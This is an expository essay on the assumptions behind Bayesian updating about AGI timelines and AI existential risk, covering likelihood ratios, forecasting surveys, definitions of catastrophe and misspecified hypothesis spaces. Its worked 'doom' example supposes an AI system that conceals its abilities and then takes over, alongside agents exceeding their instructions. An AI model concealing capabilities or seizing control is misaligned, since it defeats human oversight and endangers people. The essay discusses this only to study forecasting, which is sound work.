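# Assumptions required for valid Bayesian updating on AI timelines and existential risk

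## How a Bayesian update works and what it assumes

Bayesian updating is a method for revising the probability of a hypothesis in light of new evidence. Physicians, statisticians and philosophers of science use it, and its terms are now common in the debate about when advanced artificial intelligence will arrive and whether its arrival will end in disaster. People in that debate often write that a new AI system or a failed prediction "should update" somebody's beliefs.

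Bayesian updating about AI usually concerns two beliefs. The first is an AI timeline, a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches some defined level. That level is most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most or all intellectual work at human level. The second is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Forecasters differ in how they word the definitions of AGI and existential catastrophe.

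### The rule

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, for a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

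The prior is the probability a person gives to a hypothesis H before considering evidence E, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The likelihood of H is the probability of E if H is true. The likelihood ratio is the likelihood of one hypothesis divided by that of another.

Suppose someone gives 10 percent to the hypothesis that AGI arrives within five years. An AI system then does something that she would have expected with probability 60 percent if the hypothesis were true and 20 percent if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 3, so her odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25 percent. Likelihoods of 3 percent and 1 percent would have produced the same update, because only the ratio of the likelihoods matters. The result also depends on the starting probability, since the same ratio takes a person at 50 percent to 75 percent and a person at 1 percent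 to just under 3 percent.

Likelihoods are easy to confuse with posteriors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the difference with American mortality figures for 2000. Of the people who died that year, 57 percent were 75 or older, but only 8.2 percent of people 75 or older died. The first number is the likelihood, the probability of old age given death, and the second is the posterior, the probability of death given old age. Someone who says that a catastrophe would very probably be preceded by systems like today's has stated a likelihood, not how probable the catastrophe is.

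Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In base 10 the example becomes −0.954 + 0.477 = −0.477. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online tutorial, recommends this form mainly because it makes the strength of evidence easier to grasp. A likelihood ratio of 3 adds 0.477 whatever the starting odds. A second finding of the same strength would bring her log odds to zero, which is even odds, and a third would bring her probability to 75 percent. The sum is right only if the findings are conditionally independent, which means that, given either hypothesis, learning one does not change the probability of the others.

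The likelihood under "not-H" needs more care than it usually gets, because "AGI does not arrive within five years" covers quite different futures. Suppose there are two: progress stalls, with a prior of 60 percent, or progress continues but AGI takes fifteen years, with a prior of 30 percent. Suppose also that the surprising result had a 10 percent chance in the first and a 40 percent chance in the second. The likelihood under not-H is the average of the two, weighted by their priors: (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4) / 0.9, or 20 percent. A second person who swaps the two priors gets 30 percent. If the result had a 60 percent chance under H, her likelihood ratio is 2 instead of 3, and her posterior is 18 percent instead of 25 percent. The two people disagree about how strong the evidence is, even though they agree on the 10 percent prior for H and on how likely the result is in each specific future.

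A Bayesian update needs a hypothesis space, the full list of hypotheses among which a person divides their probability. The hypotheses should be mutually exclusive, and one of them should be true.

The simple form of the rule also requires certainty that E happened. People often lack that certainty. For example, a benchmark score may turn out to reflect test questions that leaked into a model's training data. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed averaging the two possible posteriors, weighted by one's confidence in the evidence. In the example, the posterior is 25 percent if the result is real and about 5 percent if it is not, so someone who is 80 percent sure that it is real should end at 21 percent.

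### Why update this way, and what that does not buy

The usual defence of these rules is that a person who breaks them is inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone with 75 percent confidence in a proposition and 30 percent in its negation. If she is willing to bet at those prices, she will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. She then loses $5 whether or not the proposition is true, because she has paid $105 and will collect $100. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they have extended the argument from the probabilities a person holds at one moment to how she revises them.

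The betting argument doesn't convince everyone, because a person who hates gambling may refuse the bets, and a sure loss of money looks more like a practical failing than a failing of belief. A second argument replaces betting with a score for each probability, based on its distance from the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. With squared distances, giving a proposition 75 percent and its negation 30 percent scores worse than giving them 72.5 and 27.5 percent, whether the proposition is true or false. For any set of probabilities that breaks the rules, another set scores better in every case.

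Both arguments establish only coherence, which is a weak property. After seeing a hundred ravens, all black, a person can coherently become more or less confident that the next one will be black, depending on her prior. Similarly, suppose one forecaster gives 90 percent to AGI within five years and another gives 2 percent. If both accept a likelihood ratio of 3, they will move to about 96 and 6 percent. Both updates are correct, but at least one forecaster is badly wrong about the world or about the evidence available beforehand.

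Calibration is a different test, which compares probabilities with outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, so a single forecast of AGI by 2030 is not enough. Human extinction can happen only once, so there will be no series of outcomes against which to check forecasts of it.

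### A mammogram and a model release

People disagree least about how strong evidence is when the likelihoods come from something other than opinion. A theory may entail the observation, as general relativity entails that the Sun bends light, or someone may have counted how often the observation occurs when the hypothesis is true. In such cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any remaining dispute about an experiment is about the priors.

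Medical tests are the standard example of a Bayesian update whose inputs all come from counts. *Performance measures of 8,169,869 examinations in the National Breast Cancer Screening Program* (Yao, Vy and colleagues, 2023) checked mammograms in Taiwan against the national cancer registry. Among examinations from 2010 to 2016, 26,565 were of women diagnosed with cancer within a year, and 22,356 of those (84 percent) were positive. Another 5,083,220 were of women without cancer, and 404,000 of those (8 percent) were positive. Dividing the unrounded rates gives a likelihood ratio of about 10.6. The prior odds of cancer in this group were about 1 to 191, so a positive result brings them to about 1 to 18, a probability of 5 percent.

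Even likelihoods estimated from counted cases can vary between groups. Brümmer, Katzenschlager and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of rapid point-of-care antigen-based diagnostics for SARS-CoV-2*, pooled 194 studies with 221,878 rapid COVID tests. The tests caught 72 percent of infections overall, 76 percent in people with symptoms and 57 percent in people without. The researchers attribute this gap mainly to the amount of virus in the sample. If the false-positive rate is 1.1 percent in both groups, a negative result divides the odds of infection by about four for people with symptoms and by little more than two for people without. A physician who uses one group's likelihood for the other gets the update wrong, but this much data lets her calculate the size of the error.

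METR, a research organisation, measures an AI model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a given success rate. Early in 2026 the longest 50 percent horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster recalls having predicted 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, then reached about 12 hours.

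That was surely evidence for faster progress, but its strength is a matter of judgment, because nobody can count how often worlds with early AGI and worlds with late AGI each produced an Opus 4.6. A rough calculation shows how much the judgment matters. Suppose the only candidates are a doubling of the horizon every seven months, close to the trend from 2019 to 2025, and a doubling every three and a half months, the 2025 rate in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Starting from five hours, the slower trend predicts about 6.4 hours for the new model and the faster about 8.2, both well short of 12. If single models typically scatter around the trend by a factor of 1.6 (one standard deviation, on a logarithmic scale), the likelihood ratio in favour of the faster trend is about 1.8. If they scatter by a factor of 1.3, it is about 6. A person who began at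 10 percent for the faster trend therefore ends at 16 percent or 40 percent, depending on an assumption about scatter that few people would think to state.

In practice, forecasters seldom do even this much, and update based on how surprised they were. The Redwood essay lists among its main reasons for an update that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were "significantly above my expectations". Its author treats this first surprise as weak evidence, since some models are bound to be large jumps, and gives more weight to Opus 4.6 exceeding expectations again. This reasoning is sensible, but the likelihood depends on how far a result was from one person's expectations, and a reader with different expectations has no obvious reason to adopt that likelihood.

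Formal models still depend on judgment, but they make it visible to others. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) predicts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI able to take over an AI company's coding work, from three parameters, for which it lists one forecaster's median estimates. One parameter is how much AI assistance speeds up coding today, which the forecaster puts at 2x. The evidence he weighs includes a METR study that found a speedup of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thinks is too low, and an internal Anthropic survey with an average of 4x. The model assumes that the speedup minus one grows exponentially. Starting from 1.04x instead of 4x means that this quantity starts at 0.04 instead of 3, which delays the predicted date by more than six doubling times at any given growth rate.

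A judged likelihood still has some value. Publishing percentiles before the result, as the first of these forecasters did, at least prevents a person from deciding afterwards what she would have expected. But a judged likelihood is much less well grounded than one estimated from data such as Taiwan's cancer registry.

### The complaint about failing to update

Max H's *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses a complaint that depends on judged likelihoods like these. Eliezer Yudkowsky and writers influenced by him argued in detail that smarter-than-human AI would be very dangerous. The complaint is that recent AI has not developed as those arguments led people to expect, since capabilities have grown smoothly with scale and language models behave differently from the systems the theorists described. Rival theories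 now have, or are said to have, a better record. On this view, even if the size of the update is debatable, its direction is clear, and a good Bayesian, including Yudkowsky, should make it.

Max H argues that people who see a clear direction in which to update overlook conditions that an update has to meet, though he does not try to settle whether Yudkowsky is right. He names three conditions. First, a person must be able to assume that each hypothesis is true and work out what would follow. Second, she must already have some plausible hypotheses. A detective with no idea how anyone could have committed the murder cannot use likelihoods about particular suspects. Third, she must not count dependent observations twice. Someone whose rapid COVID test gave a false negative will probably get another from the same kind of test, so the second result adds little. Max H thinks much of the recent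 news about steering language models resembles that second test.

He points out that all this is so easy with coins and patients that nobody notices doing it. The hypotheses are given in the problem, and a world in which the patient is ill looks almost exactly like the actual one. A world in which a particular theory of superintelligence is true is much harder to reason about, and he suspects that even proponents of the main theories often cannot do it for rival theories.

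The first condition applies to both critics and defenders of Yudkowsky's theory. If the critics cannot work out what the theory implied about language models, they cannot count language models against it. But if nobody can work that out, its defenders cannot count anything in its favour either, and its probability stays unchanged. Max H's remedy is to state, for each claimed update, which observation makes one specific projection more plausible than another, and why.

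His requirements do not include a prior. People can work with likelihood ratios alone, he writes, and "let the prediction markets and reality itself sort out the priors and posteriors". Some statisticians hold a similar view on principle. The biostatistician Richard Royall, for instance, argues that likelihood ratios are the proper measure of evidence because they do not depend on anyone's starting opinion. Using likelihood ratios alone works for two specific hypotheses, each with a definite prediction, but it works less well for the questions people most want answered. "AI causes an existential catastrophe" and its negation each cover many possible futures, and the likelihood of the evidence under either one depends on the prior weights given to those futures, as with the two people who disagreed about stalled progress. Anyone who has to make a decision also needs a posterior, which a likelihood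 ratio does not supply by itself.

An update about AI timelines or existential risk therefore depends on more than Max H's three conditions. In order, the assumptions are:

1. The hypotheses have definite content, so that people can agree on what would count as AGI or as an existential catastrophe.
2. The true hypothesis is on the list, and the person updating understands each hypothesis well enough to say what it predicts.
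3. The priors, for the date of AGI and for catastrophe, have some defence beyond coherence.
4. The likelihoods are at least roughly right and stay stable, both for trends in capability and for what a model's behaviour reveals about its alignment.
5. Each piece of evidence counts once.
6. Beliefs do not drift over time in a direction that the person could have predicted.
7. The resulting probabilities are calibrated, as far as anyone can check.

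## What counts as AGI and as existential catastrophe

A Bayesian update moves probability between hypotheses, so the hypotheses must not overlap, and there must be some way to tell which of them came true. Suppose a person gives 40 percent to "AGI by 2035", 40 percent to "AGI between 2036 and 2060" and 20 percent to "later or never". If she uses "AGI" both for a system that can do most office work and for one that can do every job, then a future in which the first arrives in 2032 and the second in 2050 fits two of her hypotheses. Her percentages still add up to 100, but she cannot say which hypothesis the evidence from that future supports. Written criteria for AGI would remove the overlap. They would also make it possible to tell whether two people who say 30 and 70 percent disagree about the world or are forecasting different events.

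The term "AGI" alone does not settle which systems count. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes AGI as a family of related concepts. Its working definition is a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Other forecasters ask when AI will be able to do all work, and even then the wording of the question can change the forecast date by decades.

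### Two definitions, 69 years apart

The best evidence comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and asked about human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. The survey instructed respondents in both cases to ignore any intrinsic advantage of being human, such as eligibility for a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption.

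The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. It gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037.

Read literally, these forecasts are incoherent. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task beats them at every occupation. Full automation therefore cannot arrive after HLMI, and anyone who gives HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2047 must give full automation at least a 50 percent chance by then. Individual respondents may not have broken this rule, because Grace and colleagues often put variants of a question to different random subsets of their sample. But forecasts from random subsets of one population should not differ by 69 years if the respondents have the same event in mind.

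Only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the forecast for full automation also has to allow for wars and collapses. This can explain some of the gap between the two forecasts, but probably not most of it. Suppose researchers would give HLMI an 80 percent chance by 2116 if science continues undisturbed. For disruption alone to lower the chance of full automation to 50 percent, they would have to give disruption at least a 37.5 percent chance, because 0.5 / 0.8 is 0.625. The order of the questions may also matter. Before respondents forecast full automation, they estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last. Respondents who got the HLMI question were not prompted to think about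 the hardest case.

The two dates could also be consistent. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that respondents may expect people to bar AI from fully taking over at least one job, which would explain a long delay between machines that can do everything and the end of human work. The survey asks about feasibility, so its wording rules this reading out. However, Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If researchers reviewing the definitions read the question that way, some respondents probably did too. Those respondents' answers would be coherent but would not address the question the survey asked. Grace and colleagues say that they do not know what accounts for the gap.

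The answer format affects forecasts even when the definition stays fixed. Half the respondents were given a probability and named a year ("in how many years will there be a 50 percent chance?"), while the other half were given a year and named a probability. The 50 percent point for HLMI was 17 years away under the first format and 34 years away under the second. Sarma and colleagues give the effect of framing as ten to 15 years, slightly less than this difference. The survey's median blends the two formats, so anyone who adopts it as a prior gets one centred about a decade later than the first format alone would give and about a decade earlier than the second.

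Forecasts for the two definitions remain far apart in a newer round of the survey. AI Impacts published answers from the 2024 survey in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report by Portfolio, says the forecasts now reach a 50 percent chance in 2042 for HLMI and in 2098 for the automation of all occupations. The survey team still cannot fully explain this 56-year difference.

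### Who decides that AGI has arrived

The forecasting platform Metaculus tries to make it easier to settle whether AGI has arrived by tying its questions to capability thresholds that someone can check. Some of these include robotics, according to Sarma and colleagues. In July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", so forecasts on the same platform differed by about four years depending on the criteria.

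A system can meet a checkable threshold, such as passing a fixed set of tests, while most people deny that it is AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs a panel of AI experts, relies on people's judgment instead. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition: AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that such AI exists. If they do, the median year is 2050. Someone who holds both views gives AGI by 2050 a 40 percent chance (0.8 × 0.5), not 50 percent.

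Asking what a panel will conclude also makes the forecast partly about opinion, which is easy to forget. A commenter under *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the FRI panel, describes a correction to the panel's report, which had presented a forecast of panelists' answers as a plain probability. The average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to say that AI in 2030 most closely resembled a "rapid" progress scenario. A forecaster could be certain that exactly 23 percent will say this, and so give almost no probability to a majority saying it.

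Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, in which 22.3 percent said that AGI already exists. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Someone who accepts that AGI exists cannot treat next month's model as evidence about whether it will arrive within five years, though a colleague who uses the term to mean high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) still can.

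Even with better definitions, people would still disagree. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training reach very different conclusions from the same data and definition.

### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Forecasts of catastrophe have the same problem. Grace and colleagues asked about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) hosts an FRI study's question on whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, describes a 2026 FRI question about a catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of humanity. The following table compares which outcomes would count under each question if AI caused them, leaving aside the deadlines.

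| Outcome | Extinction | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Population below 5,000 | At least 10% of people die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3,000 people survive, and humanity later recovers | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Billions live on, permanently without power over their future | No | Yes | No | No |
| One billion people die, and society recovers | No | No | No | Yes |

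The disempowerment and population wordings each include outcomes that the other leaves out, so neither probability is an upper or lower bound on the other. The third row matters most for AI, because humanity could permanently lose control without anyone dying. People may still disagree about whether a comfortable humanity that has handed its decisions to machines counts as "disempowered" and belongs in that row.

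Published probabilities often refer to different events, deadlines and conditions. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median probability of extinction alone by 2100 was 0.38 percent among superforecasters (people with strong records on short-range questions) and 3 percent among AI experts. Their own 2023 survey asked a question that included disempowerment and set no deadline, and the median answer was 5 percent. In the newer survey the median is 10 percent, according to Portfolio. Different people answered, so the differences can't all be attributed to wording. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gives the narrowest event, AI killing all humans, a probability above 10 percent within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

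Some sources define "catastrophe" much more loosely. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an MIT study defined it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The study's panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk a more than 10 percent chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2030. We can infer almost nothing about extinction from these estimates, because the world economy could absorb a $100 billion loss.

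The conditions attached to an estimate can change it as much as the choice of event does. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two high estimates of the risk. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50 percent in a statement that gave no time period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These two figures can't usefully be ranked. Someone who shares Williams's 70 percent, but thinks regulation or a slowdown has an even chance and would cut the risk to 10 percent, has an overall estimate of 40 percent.

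In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) added a similar condition to Grace and colleagues' wording, asking people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Before a Harvard talk on AI risk, the median answer among 89 attendees was in the 40–60 percent band. Kestin and Soares note that the condition may have raised the answers, but so may the attendees' choice to come, and nobody can separate the two effects from these data.

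Critics have also argued that the question itself produces the worry. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the AI Impacts survey frames its question about extinction. The survey's own results give this some support. All participants also answered a more general question, which asked them to assume that HLMI exists and divide 100 percent among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst outcome was 9 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for the direct question about extinction or disempowerment. If anything, the general question should have drawn the higher number, because it assumes HLMI exists and "extremely bad" is at least as broad. The median was 5 percent for both questions, however, so the framing seems to have affected the high estimates more than the typical one.

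Some respondents saw a version of the question that restricted the cause to human inability to control advanced AI. This narrower event should receive less probability, but 51 percent of respondents gave it a probability of 10 percent or more, compared with 47 percent for the broader one. Chance could produce a four-point gap in samples of this size. Naming a specific cause may also have made the outcome easier to imagine.

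As with AGI, shared wording does not produce agreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) points out that researchers' answers to the broader question ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

### Why a broad hypothesis has no likelihood of its own

Even a perfectly worded definition of catastrophe covers many different futures. Its likelihood is therefore a weighted average, like the one for "AGI does not arrive within five years" in the earlier example of stalled and continuing progress. For any hypothesis H that consists of scenarios s, the likelihood is

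P(E | H) = Σ P(E | s) × P(s | H)

The weights P(s | H) are the scenarios' shares of H, and these shares are prior probabilities.

Suppose "doom" contains only two scenarios. In one, an AI system conceals its abilities and takes over suddenly. In the other, humanity loses control gradually, over years of visible trouble. The evidence is a year with many public incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions. Such a year might have a probability of 0.8 during a gradual loss of control, 0.5 if there is no doom, and 0.2 before a sudden takeover, since a system concealing its abilities would avoid attention.

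Anna and Ben agree on all these numbers, and both start with a 20 percent probability of doom. Anna gives the sudden takeover 80 percent of that probability and the gradual loss 20 percent. Her likelihood under doom is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and her likelihood ratio is 0.32 / 0.5 = 0.64. Ben reverses the shares, so his likelihood is 0.68 and his ratio is 1.36. Both update correctly on the same year of incidents, but Anna's probability of doom falls to about 14 percent and Ben's rises to about 25 percent.

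Anna's ratio also changes, because the incidents shift probability between her scenarios. After the first year, she gives each scenario half of her probability of doom. If the years are independent within each scenario, a second year of the same kind has a ratio of exactly 1 and leaves her estimate at 14 percent. By the third year, the gradual scenario has an 80 percent share, her ratio is 1.36, and her estimate rises to about 18 percent. The same kind of evidence has lowered her estimate, then left it unchanged, then raised it, even though she still expects the same things from each scenario.

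Max H's advice to exchange likelihood ratios without priors therefore works only for specific scenarios. Ben cannot use Anna's ratio of 0.64 for "doom", but he can weight the ratio for each scenario by his own shares. Compared with no doom, the incidents have a ratio of 0.4 for the sudden takeover and 1.6 for the gradual loss. People still have to agree on what each scenario predicts, and "no doom" would also have to be split into scenarios.

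The likelihood of a broad hypothesis always lies within the range of its scenarios' likelihoods, so Anna's and Ben's ratios must lie between 0.4 and 1.6. The shares would matter less if every scenario that ends in catastrophe made the incidents more probable than every scenario that doesn't. Anna and Ben would then have to update in the same direction and could differ only in how far. Anyone who says the direction of an update is obvious is in effect claiming that this condition holds.

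### What GPT-6 Astra's score was evidence of

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of environments, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5 percent. On 3 September, OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The foundation's report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also gives a score of 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", and its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that Astra might begin the era of AGI, according to Insider.gr. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

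OpenAI's sentence about saturation and ARC Prize's refusal are compatible, since one concerns a test and the other a definition. The score's value as evidence of AGI depends on which definition a person holds. HLMI, a machine better than people at every task, would almost certainly solve environments that people can solve, so the likelihood of a near-perfect score given HLMI is close to 1. The strength of the evidence then depends on how likely a lesser machine would be to do equally well. If that probability is 30 percent, the likelihood ratio is about 3.3, and someone who gave 2 percent to Astra being HLMI should move to about 6 percent. If it is 90 percent, she should hardly move at all.

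That calculation uses the 99.9 percent score. A machine that meets the HLMI definition would be very unlikely to score only 62.7 percent, so the standard result is strong evidence against Astra being HLMI, unless the special harness counts as part of the machine. The definition specifies "unaided machines", and it is unclear whether the developer's software for managing the model's context counts as aid. A person has to decide this before she can tell whether the day's results should raise or lower her probability.

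The score is stronger evidence about the timeline. A rise from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in six months is unlikely if AI systems are stuck on unfamiliar environments. People who thought this was the main obstacle to AGI have good reason to expect AGI sooner, but those who expected the delay to come from physical work, or from the cost of replacing people in every task, have much less reason to change their forecasts.

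## When the true hypothesis is missing or poorly understood

Anna and Ben drew different conclusions from the same year of incidents, but they used the same list of possible futures. Their calculations were sound only if that list included the true future. Bayes' rule redistributes probability among the listed hypotheses, so a missing hypothesis stays at zero however well it fits the evidence.

The usual precaution is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on the list", so that one of the hypotheses must be true. But the catch-all has no definite content, so nobody can say how probable it makes any piece of evidence.

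### What "something else" predicts

Suppose a forecaster gives 45 percent to each of two theories of AI progress, H1 and H2, and 10 percent to "something else". She then sees a result that had a probability of 0.02 under H1 and 0.01 under H2. If she ignores the remaining 10 percent, H1 rises to 67 percent, even though H1 made the result very unlikely. To include "something else", she needs to estimate how probable the result was under it, and her answer depends heavily on that estimate.

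| P(result given "something else") | H1 | H2 | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 13% | 60% |
| 1 | 8% | 4% | 88% |

She can be certain only that H1's probability should be between 8 and 67 percent. But H1 remains twice as probable as H2 in every row, because the catch-all changes only the total by which she divides both.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, build a version of Bayesianism on this fact. Their catch-all is the set of all probability functions over the evidence that no current theory produces. They conclude that we cannot say what probability the catch-all gives to any observation, and they agree with the philosopher Abner Shimony that it should have no definite prior. Its prior and likelihood stay in their formulas as unknowns. These unknowns make each theory's posterior impossible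 to compute, but they cancel out of the ratio of any two theories' posteriors.

That ratio does not give anyone the probability of an existential catastrophe, because "something else" may contain catastrophes and safe futures in unknown proportions.

The catch-all matters less when the listed theories predicted the evidence well. If their likelihoods were 0.8 and 0.4 instead of 0.02 and 0.01, H1 would end between 56 and 67 percent whatever the catch-all predicted, because an unknown theory's likelihood can't be much higher than 0.8. The catch-all therefore matters most after a result that surprised everybody, which is also when people are most inclined to announce an update.

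Wenmackers and Romeijn give the example of a food inspector. She assumes that 1 percent of dishes carry salmonella in a kitchen that takes precautions, and 20 percent in a kitchen that doesn't. She orders five dishes, and all five test positive. The probability of this result is 1 in 10 billion if the kitchen is careful and about 1 in 3,000 if it is careless. If she initially considered the two equally likely, she should now be 99.99997 percent sure that the kitchen is careless. Instead, she wonders whether her test strips are contaminated, which would have made five positives certain. Even if she would have given contamination a probability of only 1 in 1,000 beforehand, its probability is now about 86 percent.

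The rule that only the ratio of likelihoods matters therefore holds only when the list of hypotheses is complete. The inspector could not tell from her ratio of about three million to one that both of her hypotheses had predicted the evidence badly. Any sufficiently detailed observation is improbable under every theory, so a low likelihood alone is no cause for alarm, but she should worry if she can imagine an explanation that would have made the observation far more probable.

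### Certainty about a false hypothesis

More evidence does not necessarily help. Suppose someone flips a fair coin, but her list contains only two hypotheses: that the probability of heads is 0.3, or that it is 0.6. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 0.6, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

50 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 50 × ln(0.4/0.7) ≈ 6.68

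which corresponds to odds of about 800 to 1. If she began with even odds, she is now 99.9 percent sure of a false hypothesis. Another 100 flips with the same even split would bring the odds to about 630,000 to 1. Chance can still disturb a short run, and in about one run of 100 flips in seven there are so few heads that the evidence favours 0.3. After 1,000 flips that almost never happens.

Statisticians call this situation misspecification: no hypothesis on the list is true. They measure how far a hypothesis is from the truth by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log likelihood ratio per observation in favour of the truth:

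D = Σ p_true(x) × ln[p_true(x) / p_hypothesis(x)]

For the fair coin, D is 0.020 for the hypothesis of 0.6 and 0.087 for the hypothesis of 0.3. The difference of 0.067 per flip adds up to the 6.68 above after 100 flips. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove that, under conditions on the prior and on the complexity of the list, the posterior concentrates near the listed hypothesis with the smallest divergence, even if that hypothesis is false.

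*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that several hypotheses may survive in the long run and that the posterior need not settle on any fixed division among them. Suppose the coin is fair, but the only hypotheses are that it lands heads with probability 0.4 or 0.6. Both are equally far from the truth, and if they start out equally likely, the odds for 0.6 equal 1.5 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. After 10,000 flips, heads can easily lead by 100, which gives odds of about 4 × 10^17 to 1 for 0.6. But tails will eventually take the lead, and someone who keeps flipping will alternate forever between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

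These theorems concern long runs of independent observations from a single source. Even for such observations, *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) finds that the result needs more assumptions than one might expect, and it offers only a preliminary extension to changing sources. News items about AI aren't independent, and their source changes, so we can't use the theorems to predict where a forecaster's beliefs will end up. But the coin example shows that evidence can make someone very sure and still leave them wrong.

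A list of hypotheses that omits the true one can still give the right answer to a particular question. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that fitting a curve to noisy data can recover the correct curve even if we wrongly assume that the noise is normally distributed. Theories that are wrong about how AGI will work might likewise give roughly the right date for its arrival. But nobody has proved which mistakes are harmless in theories of AGI, as has been done for curve fitting.

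The solution in the coin example is to test the surviving hypothesis against the data instead of against its rival. If the probability of heads were 0.6, 1,000 flips should give about 600 heads, with a standard deviation of about 15, so a count of 500 rules it out. A comparison of only two growth curves for AI capability needs the same check, because one curve will always fit better than the other, even if both are wrong.

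### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

A failed check shows that something is missing but not what it is. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat to estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses his estimate as an example of a failed theory. Radioactive decay heats the Earth, but nobody knew about radioactivity then, so Kelvin could not have included it among his hypotheses.

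The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks that scientists are often in Kelvin's position. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* summarises his argument that our best theories in fundamental science very probably have unconceived rivals that are at least as plausible on present evidence. This undermines eliminative reasoning, in which people accept an explanation because they have ruled out the others. Stanford supports his claim with historical evidence. Votsis's review of Stanford's book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) describes a record of scientists failing to think of alternatives that were about as well confirmed as the theories of their day.

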